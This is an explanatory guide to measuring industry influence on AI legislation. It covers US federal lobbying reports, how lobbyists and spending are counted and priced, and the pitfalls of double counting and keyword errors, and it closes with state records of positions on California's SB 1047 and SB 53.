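# Measuring industry influence on AI legislation through lobbying and campaign disclosures

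## Deciding what to measure and which records can show it

Industry influence on AI legislation is the effect that companies and their associations have on AI laws and rules. Companies seek it by hiring lobbyists, paying for election advertising, sending executives to testify before legislators and writing to agencies about draft rules. In the United States and the European Union, much of this activity leaves a public record, either because disclosure rules require lobbyists and political committees to report it or because an institution publishes its own proceedings. Researchers, journalists and campaigners use these records to calculate figures such as the industry's share of all AI lobbyists. The records document what companies did much better than how it affected laws and rules, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring influence.

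### From resources to outcomes

Lobbying can be studied as a chain with four links: resources, access, position and policy outcome. An actor uses resources, such as money and staff, to gain access to the people who write the law. Through that access, or in public, it puts forward a position, meaning a request about a specific provision. A policy outcome follows, which may or may not reflect the request. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) describes how researchers who work case by case look for evidence along such a chain, from a group's preferences and its attempts to influence officials to the officials' responses and the final text. Dür also describes a common problem with this method, which is that lobbying behind closed doors leaves gaps in the evidence that a strict researcher may mistake for a lack of influence.

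*Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of contact with officials. "Involvement" is contact that a group can make whenever it likes, such as a written submission to an open consultation. "Access" is contact that a policymaker has to grant, such as an invitation to a hearing or a seat on a closed advisory committee. The number of written submissions therefore measures a group's effort, while the number of invitations to testify also reflects the committee's preferences.

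In US federal lobbying, a client is the organisation that the lobbying is done for. A quarterly LD-2 report lists the client's lobbying issues, its lobbyists and one total dollar amount. The states run their own disclosure systems. Election finance filings cover super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Super PACs mainly make independent expenditures, which support or oppose a candidate without coordination with any campaign. Some of their money comes from 501(c)(4) organisations, non-profits that may engage in politics and generally need not disclose their donors publicly.

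Congressional committees publish testimony, and federal agencies keep comment dockets, which are public files of written submissions on proposed rules or requests for information. The EU's institutions share a Transparency Register of organisations that try to influence them, and the Commission and Parliament publish lists of their meetings with these organisations.

| Record | Link it covers | What it leaves open |
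|---|---|---|
| LD-2 reports | Resources, plus the topics of lobbying | The client's position, and AI's share of the total |
| State lobbying records | Resources; in some states, support for or opposition to a named bill | Which clause the client wanted to change |
| Election finance filings | Resources | The donors behind some groups, and what they want on AI |
| Hearing records | Access and positions | Private meetings, and why the committee chose these witnesses |
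| Comment dockets | Involvement and positions | Whether a comment moved the agency |
| EU Transparency Register | Resources | Spending on any one law |
| EU meeting lists | Access | What the visitors asked for |
| Bills, amendments and final rules | Outcomes | Who caused them |

An LD-2 report can show that a client lobbied on a topic without showing which side it took. Two clients can both list "federal AI framework" when one supports the bill and the other opposes it. To learn each client's position, a researcher has to match the report with testimony, a comment or a public statement from the same organisation.

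### How AI law comes about

Few AI bills become federal law in the United States. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, scanned 82,967 bills from the six Congresses since 2015 and found 558 with AI titles, of which 14, or about one in forty, became law.

Congress also delegates lawmaking to federal agencies. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026).

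States pass their own AI laws, and much of the lobbying in Washington concerns preemption, meaning federal law or action that blocks or overrides them. A bipartisan House draft would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would pair preemption with a duty of care for AI firms (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January 2027, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

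Most federal bills die, so an actor that wants no law usually gets that outcome with or without lobbying. A study that looks only at enacted laws will miss successful blocking, but crediting every dead bill to its opponents will greatly overstate how often blocking succeeds.

In the EU, the Commission, which is the executive, proposes a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text, usually in closed three-way talks known as trilogues. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, took this route. The timing of lobbying matters, as Dür shows with the example of a directive that passes with hardly any visible lobbying. Interest groups may have been powerless, or they may have settled its contents before the Commission published anything.

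### What influence and capture mean

Scholars have no agreed definition of influence, as Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) observe in *Lobbying Influence*. Many start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. Applied to legislation, influence is a change in a policy outcome that would not have happened without the actor's effort. Spending, access and agreement with the outcome are not themselves influence. The definition deliberately requires effort, so it excludes cases where legislators soften a bill because they fear that a firm will invest elsewhere, though the firm never contacted them. Dür counts this "structural power" as a channel of influence, but it will not appear in lobbying records.

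A common substitute for measuring influence directly is preference attainment, which is how much closer the final policy is to an actor's stated position than the starting point was. Suppose a draft AI law has a strictness of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, a company asks for 20, and the final law has a strictness of 50. The gap between the law and the company's position shrank from 60 points to 30, so the company attained 30 points. But its influence depends on how strict the law would have been if the company had stayed silent, which nobody can observe. The company had no influence if the law would have ended at 50 anyway, and 30 points of influence if it would have stayed at 80.

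If the final law lands at 90, the company has lost ground. But if rival groups would otherwise have pushed the law to 100, its lobbying still changed the outcome by 10 points. Researchers use causal tests to try to estimate where the law would have landed without the lobbying.

The choice of influence measure can reverse a finding. Oeri and colleagues surveyed 312 organisations and other stakeholders in Swiss energy policy and measured influence in three ways. Stakeholders with larger political budgets rated their own influence higher, and their peers also rated them as more influential, but they had lower preference attainment. This may be because actors spend most when they expect to lose, though a survey of this kind cannot confirm that.

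American research is similarly split. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts two major studies. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues over four years and found no consistent link between lobbying resources and success. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the positions of leading interest groups with outcomes on over 2,000 policy questions and came to a different conclusion.

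Regulatory capture is a narrower and more serious charge than influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that no company sought is therefore not capture, and neither is a good law that companies pushed through. The definition covers weak rules as well as strict ones, so a company that lobbies a safety requirement out of a bill can also be engaged in capture. Public debate about AI mostly focuses on strict rules, following the economist George Stigler's model, in which established firms welcome heavy regulation because it keeps newcomers out.

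Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. Regulation must move away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and the industry must intend it. They say anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that regulation shifted away from it and toward the industry, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. In its weak form, the industry reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation.

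The account of the public interest is the hardest part to supply for AI. In a ProMarket post, Carpenter proposed statutes as one benchmark: if Congress has passed a law and the courts have upheld it, an agency that departs from the law's purpose under industry pressure shows signs of capture. This works for agency rules but helps little with legislation, because companies are trying to shape the statute itself and even the goals are in dispute. Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals from 17 expert interviews.

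### When a match proves nothing

Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, warns that when a legislature adopts a provision a company asked for, the match does not establish capture, although generations of scholars have treated it as if it did. The company may have voiced what many citizens also wanted. Officials may have had sound reasons to give weight to certain features of the firms. Or the interests of the public and the industry may have coincided on that point.

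Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with the US workplace limits on cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had met it, and he inferred that they valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could equally have lasted because of inertia, the many points at which American institutions can stall a change, or broad public support. The same problem arises when an AI developer backs a law requiring tests it already runs. The developer may want to burden its rivals or may think the tests prevent harm, and its support alone is consistent with either motive.

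Industry participation can also make law better. Companies know how their systems work, and regulators often do not. Wei and colleagues call some participation inevitable and desirable for this reason, and consider expertise and visibility particularly important in AI. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. If a software firm points out that a draft definition of "AI system" would include ordinary spreadsheets, and the drafters correct it, the firm has influenced the draft and the public has lost nothing. Whether a change was good therefore has to be judged separately from whether industry influenced it.

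### Four choices before the first count

Before counting anything, a researcher must choose the unit of analysis and the period, and define "AI" and "industry". The example below uses five invented clients to find what share of AI lobbying in one year came from industry.

| Client | Lobbyists | Active | Issue reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 8 | All year | Artificial intelligence |
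| Chipmaker | 4 | All year | Export controls on advanced semiconductors |
| Software trade association | 3 | All year | Artificial intelligence |
| Safety charity | 2 | All year | Artificial intelligence |
| Civil rights group | 1 | July to December | Artificial intelligence |

The first measure counts clients over the whole year, uses the phrase "artificial intelligence" as the test for AI, and treats only individual companies as industry. Four clients pass the test and one is a company, so the industry's share is 25%.

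Counting lobbyist-client pairs, each being one lobbyist working for one client, raises the share to 8 of 14, or 57%. A person who lobbies for both the developer and the trade association then counts twice. Spending is another possible unit, but it is an imperfect proxy for work done. *When are lobbying expenditures a good proxy for lobbying activity* uses data from Wisconsin, where organisations report both spending and hours. The two are closely correlated overall, but less so for contract lobbyists than for in-house staff. The level of grouping also matters. Oeri and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Heike Klüver in which the combined economic power of a lobbying camp was associated with success, while the economic power of an individual member was associated with a lower chance of it.

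The choice of period has a smaller effect in this example. In the first half of the year, the civil rights group is absent and the company's share of clients is one in three. The dates can matter much more in real data. The six Senate hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses all took place in 2023 and 2024, under a Democratic majority, and a change of majority changes who chooses the witnesses. For an EU law, a count that starts with the Commission's proposal misses any earlier lobbying.

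Whether to count the chipmaker depends on the definition of AI. Its filing never mentions AI, but export controls on advanced chips are among the most important AI policies a government has. With the chipmaker included, two of five clients are companies, or 40%. A search of official bill titles would also miss the National AI Initiative Act, which became law as part of an annual defence authorisation act. Tran and colleagues included related terms such as "large language model" in their search for comment dockets, then kept only the dockets that led to a government response.

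Counting the trade association as industry raises the original count to two of four clients, or 50%. Wei and colleagues count trade associations, cloud companies and businesses that merely deploy AI as industry players. Tran and colleagues put trade associations in a separate category from businesses. A hospital chain that buys diagnostic software would be industry under Wei and colleagues' scheme, but it would hardly fit the "technology industry" label that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* applies to witnesses.

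If a researcher makes all four changes, counting pairs in the first half of the year and including both the chipmaker and the trade association as industry, the share for the same five clients rises from 25% to 88% (15 of 17). Researchers can guard against this by settling the definitions before looking at the totals and publishing the result under at least one alternative to each definition.

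## Counting and pricing AI lobbying in US federal reports

Most published counts of AI lobbyists in the United States draw on the reports that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Congress wrote the act because earlier disclosure laws had failed. The act's findings, now in the U.S. Code (2021), attribute that failure partly to unclear wording, weak enforcement and poor guidance on who had to register. The current rules are more precise, but they still leave some people out of the data and require the others to disclose little about what they wanted.

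### Who has to register

The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who receive the filings, explains the rules. A person is a lobbyist for a client if they are paid, make more than one lobbying contact for the client, and spend at least 20% of their time working for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication with a covered official on the client's behalf, such as a call to a congressional aide about a bill. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and senior political appointees. Research and planning are not contacts, but they count towards the 20%.

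Small amounts of lobbying do not require registration. A lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it no more than $3,500 for lobbying in a quarter, and an organisation with in-house lobbyists is exempt if it spends no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. These thresholds rose from $3,000 and $14,000 in January 2025 and are adjusted for inflation every four years, according to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025).

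These sums are so low that the 20% test probably excludes more people than they do. In one example from the guidance, two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. One talks to officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying. The other spends 25% of his time for the client on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays. A later section estimates how much lobbying the reports miss.

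### What an LD-2 report contains

A lobbying firm files a separate LD-2 report for each client every quarter, while an organisation with in-house lobbyists files one report on its own lobbying. Reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends. The most recent reports, for the third quarter of 2026, were due on October 20, and the next are due in January 2027.

The filer picks one or more codes from a fixed list of broad issues, such as taxes, defence or health. Under each code, the filer describes the specific issues in free text, including any bill numbers, names the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, and lists the lobbyists who worked on them. The list has no code for AI, so AI lobbying shows up only in the free text, under whichever broader code the filer chose. Lobbyists must also disclose any covered government job they held in the 20 years before they began lobbying for the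 client.

The report gives one good-faith estimate of the total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000, which overstates its income by 75%. Filers below $5,000 only tick a box. The rounding error is small relative to Meta's total but can be large for a small non-profit.

Besides the client's position, the report leaves out which officials the lobbyists met and how much of the money went to each issue.

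An in-house filer's spending total must include lobbying by employees who are not legally lobbyists and so are not named, such as a chief executive who flies to Washington for one meeting. An organisation may report its Washington office's whole budget if it believes in good faith that this is close to the true cost of its lobbying. Dividing the total by the number of named lobbyists therefore does not give the cost of a lobbyist.

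### From download to count

Filers send the same reports to the House and the Senate, so a researcher needs only one set. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) used the House data in *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Hillier pulled reports through the Senate's programming interface for *Feeling the Elephant*. Filers can amend a report, so the researcher should keep only the latest version.

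The next step is to search the free text. Tanglis and O'Grady flagged reports that mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres, variants such as "A.I.", or a few related terms, including "large language model" and "facial recognition". About 90% of the lobbyists they found in 2025 matched the search for artificial intelligence itself.

The researcher then merges clients that belong to the same corporate group. A subsidiary that is a separate legal entity normally decides for itself whether it has to register, so one group can appear under several names. Tanglis and O'Grady combined Waymo with Google and Red Hat with IBM. Subcontracting creates another kind of duplicate. If a lobbying firm hires a second firm to help with a client, the second firm registers its client as the first firm "on behalf of" the original client. A search of the client field for exact company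 names will miss the second firm's report.

Counts should keep trade associations separate from their members, because the act treats the association as the client. Members that help direct the lobbying and contribute more than $5,000 in a quarter normally appear as affiliates, although an association can instead point to a public membership list on its website. Affiliate entries can help researchers trace companies that lobby through an association.

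Finally, the researcher classifies and counts the clients. Tanglis and O'Grady divided clients into corporate, which include companies and their trade groups, and non-corporate, such as unions, universities and advocacy organisations. They then sorted the companies by industry.

### What the counting unit changes

Tanglis and O'Grady reported their results in three units and separately counted lobbyists who mentioned data centres. The growth rates below are recalculated from their yearly figures.

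| Unit | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth 2022–2025 | Growth 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 304 | 821 | 1,024 | 237% | 25% |
| Lobbyists | 1,332 | 3,101 | 3,570 | 168% | 15% |
| Lobbyist-client pairs | 1,672 | 4,792 | 6,110 | 265% | 28% |
| Data centre lobbyists | 68 | 153 | 406 | 497% | 165% |

The number of clients doesn't change when a company expands its team from two lobbyists to twenty, nor does the number of lobbyists when one person takes on five more AI clients. Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count lobbyist-client pairs because that captures both changes. But pairs can involve very different amounts of work, from a couple of phone calls to a full-time job. The yearly totals count each pair once, so adding up the four quarters would count lasting relationships up to four times.

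The number of clients reporting AI lobbying more than tripled between 2022 and 2025, while the average number of AI lobbyists per client rose only from 5.5 to 6.0. Most of the growth therefore came from organisations that had not reported AI lobbying before, rather than from larger teams.

Growth figures also depend on the base year. All three main measures were roughly flat from 2020 to 2022 and jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Growth measured from 2022 includes the whole jump, while growth in the latest year was much slower.

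Tanglis and O'Grady give two growth rates for data centre lobbyists, 497% in the PDF and 449% in the main text of the web version. The web version's key findings give "nearly 500 percent". The PDF is correct, because an increase from 68 to 406 is 497%. The 449% figure matches growth from 74, the number for 2023, and probably comes from using the wrong base year. Either way, the base is small, and the category gained 338 people over the three years, compared with 2,238 for AI lobbyists as a whole.

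The most quoted result is that 26% of all federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. Moore (2026) reported it in *AI Boom on K Street*, under a headline that one in four lobbyists "now work on AI". The figure is 3,570 AI lobbyists divided by 13,699, the total number of federal lobbyists from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics. A lobbyist who mentioned AI for one client in one quarter counts as much as one who worked only on AI all year. The 26% therefore measures how widely the subject has spread among lobbyists, and AI's share of lobbying work is certainly smaller.

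Tanglis and O'Grady also note that AI would have ranked fourth among lobbying issues in 2025, behind the federal budget, taxes and health. They warn that the totals are not directly comparable, because the other issues' totals come from the codes that filers chose, while the AI total comes from a text search across all codes. A text search for "defense" would probably raise that issue's total too.

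### What the corporate share includes

Corporate clients accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs, or 82%. Tanglis and O'Grady call these pairs "lobbyists", but the corporate share of clients or of individual lobbyists could be different. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit with 51.

The 82% figure reliably shows that most paid AI lobbying is done for business, but not that 82% of lobbyists were pushing in the same direction. The corporate side includes hospitals, retailers and drug companies, as well as industries in conflict with AI developers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that the Recording Industry Association of America, whose industry wants Washington to protect copyright from AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million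 in 2025. It also reports that the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. Separating these groups requires coding their positions, which a later section covers.

Industry labels can also mislead. Tanglis and O'Grady used a standard stock market classification, in which software and services companies had 1,448 pairs. They describe this as 30% of AI lobbyists, but it is 24% of all pairs and 29% of corporate pairs. The same classification puts Meta and Google under media and entertainment, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz under financial services. Their finding that most AI lobbying comes from outside the traditional technology sector depends partly on these labels.

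### Keyword errors

Different search terms can produce very different trends. Henshall (2024) reported in TIME that the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, an increase of 185%. Tanglis and O'Grady's figures for the same years are 304 and 594, an increase of 95%. Their increase is probably smaller because their broader search also included subjects such as autonomous vehicles, which companies were already lobbying on before ChatGPT. Public Citizen's own 2024 study did not search for data centres, so its totals are not comparable with the newer ones either.

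Some errors are mechanical. A search that ignores capitalization and word boundaries will find "AI" in "Medicaid" and "airport", "ASIC" (a type of chip) in "basic", and "IoT" (internet of things) in "biotechnology". Matching only whole words prevents these errors.

Words with several meanings are harder to handle. Hillier found that "safety" could refer either to protecting children from harmful content or to preventing harm from misaligned AI systems, and a technology company may well lobby on both. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists online child safety among the main subjects of Meta's lobbyists. Almost all of Hillier's matches for preemption were false, because preemption of state AI laws became prominent only in mid-2025, and nearly all earlier filings that used the word in that Congress concerned financial institutions.

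Searches also miss relevant lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady suspect that some clients that listed "energy infrastructure" were lobbying on data centres. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes a filing for the chipmaker Nvidia that covered international trade in the semiconductor industry. That phrase contains no AI term, although the sale of AI chips to China was one of the company's biggest policy concerns.

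A researcher can reduce false matches by requiring an ambiguous word to appear in the same section of the report as an AI term, and can estimate the remaining error by hand. Suppose a search flags 1,000 reports, and 30 of the 200 that the researcher checks have nothing to do with AI. That means about 85% of the flagged reports, or 850, are about AI. The researcher then reads a random sample of all reports, flagged or not, and finds 50 about AI, of which the search had flagged 40. The search therefore finds only about 80% of the reports about AI, and the corrected estimate is 850 divided by 0.8, or about 1,060. The two errors nearly cancel out here, but they may not for every type of client.

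### Pricing one report

Pricing AI lobbying is harder than counting it because a client can list several unrelated subjects under one undivided amount, a practice called issue bundling. For example, Hillier cites a fourth-quarter 2024 report in which the lobbying firm West Front Strategies disclosed $60,000 from Microsoft and named three lobbyists.

The report lists ten items for $60,000. One section names seven of them: artificial intelligence, emerging technologies, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, a law on online platform liability, and proposals on government surveillance. Another section covers antitrust and competition policy, and a third names two patent bills.

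Assigning the whole $60,000 to AI gives an upper bound. An equal split across the ten items gives AI $6,000, or $12,000 if "emerging technologies" also counts as AI. If only one item counts as AI, splitting the money equally between the three sections and then between the seven items in the relevant section gives about $2,900. Rounding adds a small error, since the true payment could have been anywhere from $55,000 to $65,000.

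These figures are all estimates. An equal split assumes that the lobbyists spent as much effort on each patent bill as on AI, and nothing in the report supports that. The real lower bound is close to zero, because the lobbyists may have mentioned AI only in passing. The split also changes if part of the report is missing. Hillier's scrape missed the antitrust and patent sections, and dividing by the seven remaining items would have raised the AI estimate to about $8,600.

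The same report adds one client, three lobbyists and three lobbyist-client pairs to a count, whichever dollar figure for AI is right, because counts do not measure spending. For a total across many reports, the most defensible approach is to publish the full-value sum as a ceiling and the equal-split sum beside it. The gap between the two sums will be smaller for a startup that lobbies on little except AI than for Microsoft.

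### Counting the same money twice

Microsoft also has in-house lobbyists, so it files its own report, which must include what it pays outside firms. The $60,000 that West Front disclosed is therefore already in Microsoft's total, and adding the two figures would count it twice.

*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Microsoft spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying in total and paid outside firms more than $772,000 for lobbying that included AI. Adding the two figures counts the outside fees twice and gives about $3.2 million, which is 32% too high. The safe rule is to use the client's own report if it files one, and to add up outside firms' reports only for clients that do not.

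Trade association dues can be counted twice. A company that files its own report has to include the part of its dues that pays for lobbying, and the association reports the same money when it spends it. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), an analysis by the political reform group Issue One, puts first-quarter lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million. That total counts the dues twice unless Issue One subtracted them.

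Companies' lobbyist counts can overlap as well. Issue One found 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the same quarter. Because 30 of them represented at least two of the six, adding the companies' separate lists would give at least 337.

### When the total includes state lobbying

The act lets many organisations, including charities, companies and trade associations, use the tax code's definitions of lobbying when reporting their expenses. These definitions include lobbying of state governments and grass-roots lobbying (appeals to the public to contact legislators), both of which the act's own definition excludes. An organisation that chooses a tax method may not subtract these expenses from the total it reports.

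Suppose two companies each spend $1 million on federal lobbying, $600,000 on state lobbying and $400,000 on grass-roots campaigns. The company that uses the act's definitions reports $1 million, and the one that uses the tax definitions reports about $2 million. This matters for AI because companies are fighting state AI bills while seeking federal preemption. A company that uses the tax definitions could report a surge in spending on its federal forms even if all the extra money went to state lobbying.

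The tax definitions also cover fewer executive branch officials, so an organisation that uses them may name fewer lobbyists, even though using them can raise its reported spending. Each in-house report has a box that identifies the method, and a researcher should check it before comparing two companies or following one company over time.

### What the latest totals count

Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, publishes the best-known total for AI lobbying. By its count, lobbying firms received almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, of which almost $92 million came in the first three quarters and a record $37.2 million in the fourth. Bloomberg Government adds up the full income that outside firms reported on any filing containing one of 33 keywords, which range from "artificial intelligence" to "smart glasses". This method overstates AI spending by counting bundled filings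 in full, but it also leaves out in-house lobbying.

The $130 million is about 2.5% of the $5.3 billion that Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* gives for all federal lobbying in 2025, far below the 26% of lobbyists who mentioned AI. Neither percentage is AI's true share of lobbying, because the first omits in-house AI work and the second counts occasional AI lobbyists in full.

Oprysko reports a Bloomberg Government total of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. This implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government reported for the fourth quarter of 2025 and called a record. Bloomberg Government must have changed its method or data between the two reports. Comparing their totals would show a 42% increase in three months, but only the 36% year-over-year increase is safe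 to use.

Leaving out in-house lobbying also distorts the ranking of companies. Coretsu, a little-known startup that sells AI tools to the government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in that quarter, and only Microsoft paid outside firms more. In the companies' own reports, Meta was the biggest technology spender, with $7.1 million, followed by Amazon with $4.4 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

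Company totals, by contrast, include in-house work but cover every subject. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports, using Bloomberg's figures, that Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. Adding these to the $130 million would count payments to outside firms twice and include lobbying on digital taxes and content moderation.

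Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor. That was almost unchanged from the $5.8 million Axios reported for the same quarter a year earlier in *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). AI developers and chipmakers account for most of the recent growth. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier.

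*Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 ore, gives almost $6 million for the same three companies in the same quarter. For the second quarter, POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million, but Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.25 million for Nvidia, a total of $4.42 million. POGO's figures are about $1.6 million higher in both quarters.

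Double counting of outside firms' fees could explain the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI together paid outside firms $820,000 in the first quarter, and Nvidia also hires outside firms. POGO may also have used a different list of filings. The lower figure fits the companies' own totals better, and it implies growth of about a third over the second quarter instead of 23%.

| Source | Period | Total | What it counts |
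|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | 2025 | Almost $130 million | Outside firms' income from all filings with an AI keyword |
| Oprysko | Q1 2026 | Over $53 million | Outside firms' AI-related income; not comparable with the row above |
| Issue One | Q1 2026 | $20 million | All federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations |
| Gold | Q3 2026 | $5.9 million | All federal lobbying by Meta |
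| POGO | Q3 2026 | About $7.5 million | All federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, possibly with some fees counted twice |
| 24 ore | Q3 2026 | Almost $6 million | All federal lobbying by the same three companies |

Even an accurate total for AI lobbying would include work that has little to do with AI law. Oprysko found that some organisations hiring lobbyists for the first time, including startups, want to sell AI tools to federal agencies, while others mainly want to follow events in Washington. Stan lists defence procurement among the subjects OpenAI and Anthropic reported. To measure pressure on legislation, a researcher should publish separate totals for reports that name a bill or a regulatory question and reports that only mention procurement or contracts.

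## Using state records that show who supported or opposed an AI bill

State legislatures have passed most of the binding AI law in the United States. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) counts 1,093 AI-related bills across the 50 states in that year's sessions. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025. Some state records also show whether a lobbying client supported or opposed a bill, which is the biggest gap in the federal reports.

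### Three kinds of record

California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to file quarterly reports listing the bills they lobbied on and the total they spent, but not whether they supported or opposed each bill. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Their opposition to the bill is clear only from their public criticism of it.

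During the legislative session, the Colorado General Assembly's *Lobbyist Transparency Act* (2019) requires professional lobbyists to file a report within 72 hours of taking on a bill or changing position. They must give the bill number and state whether the client is supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring the bill. Clients do not file reports, according to the Colorado Secretary of State, so the register depends on how each lobbyist describes the client's position. Iowa and Massachusetts also ask lobbyists for a position on each bill.

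The last kind of record is the bill analysis, which legislative staff write before a hearing or a floor vote. In California, these analyses usually end with lists of the organisations for and against the bill, based mainly on the letters those organisations sent.

| Record | Fields | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California lobbying reports | Organisation, bills lobbied on, total for the quarter | Position, and the amount spent on each bill |
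| Colorado register | Lobbyist, client, bill, position, start and end dates | The change the client wanted, and its reasons |
| California bill analyses | Names for and against, date of the check, extracts from the arguments | Money, lobbyists, and anyone who did not write in |

### SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest AI models adopt safety protocols before training, install shutdown mechanisms and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

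The sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth-led group Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz and the main technology trade groups opposed the bill. Anthropic offered in July 2024 to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and Fortune reported that the company became more favorable to the bill after its author, Senator Scott Wiener, made several of the changes.

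Positions on SB 1047 need dates because the bill's text changed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the text of March 20. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) analyses the text of June 5, with further amendments already proposed. An organisation listed as an opponent in April but missing in June may have changed its mind or may have been responding to changes in the bill.

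A position table should have one row for each organisation's position on each version of the bill. The researcher copies the position exactly as the source words it, records the source, and leaves scoring for later. A few rows for the two California bills would look like this.

| Organisation | Bill and version | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047, August 2024 | Against | Registration shows the lobbying; public criticism shows the side |
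| Anthropic | SB 1047, before the August amendments | Support if amended | Letter to the legislature |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, after them | More supportive | Press report |
| Economic Security California Action | SB 53, September 5, 2025 | For (co-sponsor) | Floor analysis |
| TechNet | SB 53, September 5, 2025 | Against | Floor analysis |
| Anthropic | SB 53, September 2025 | For | Public endorsement only |

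SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the analysis for the final Senate vote, lists 48 supporters and 8 opponents. The opponents are all trade or business groups: the Business Software Alliance, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association, the Insights Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechNet.

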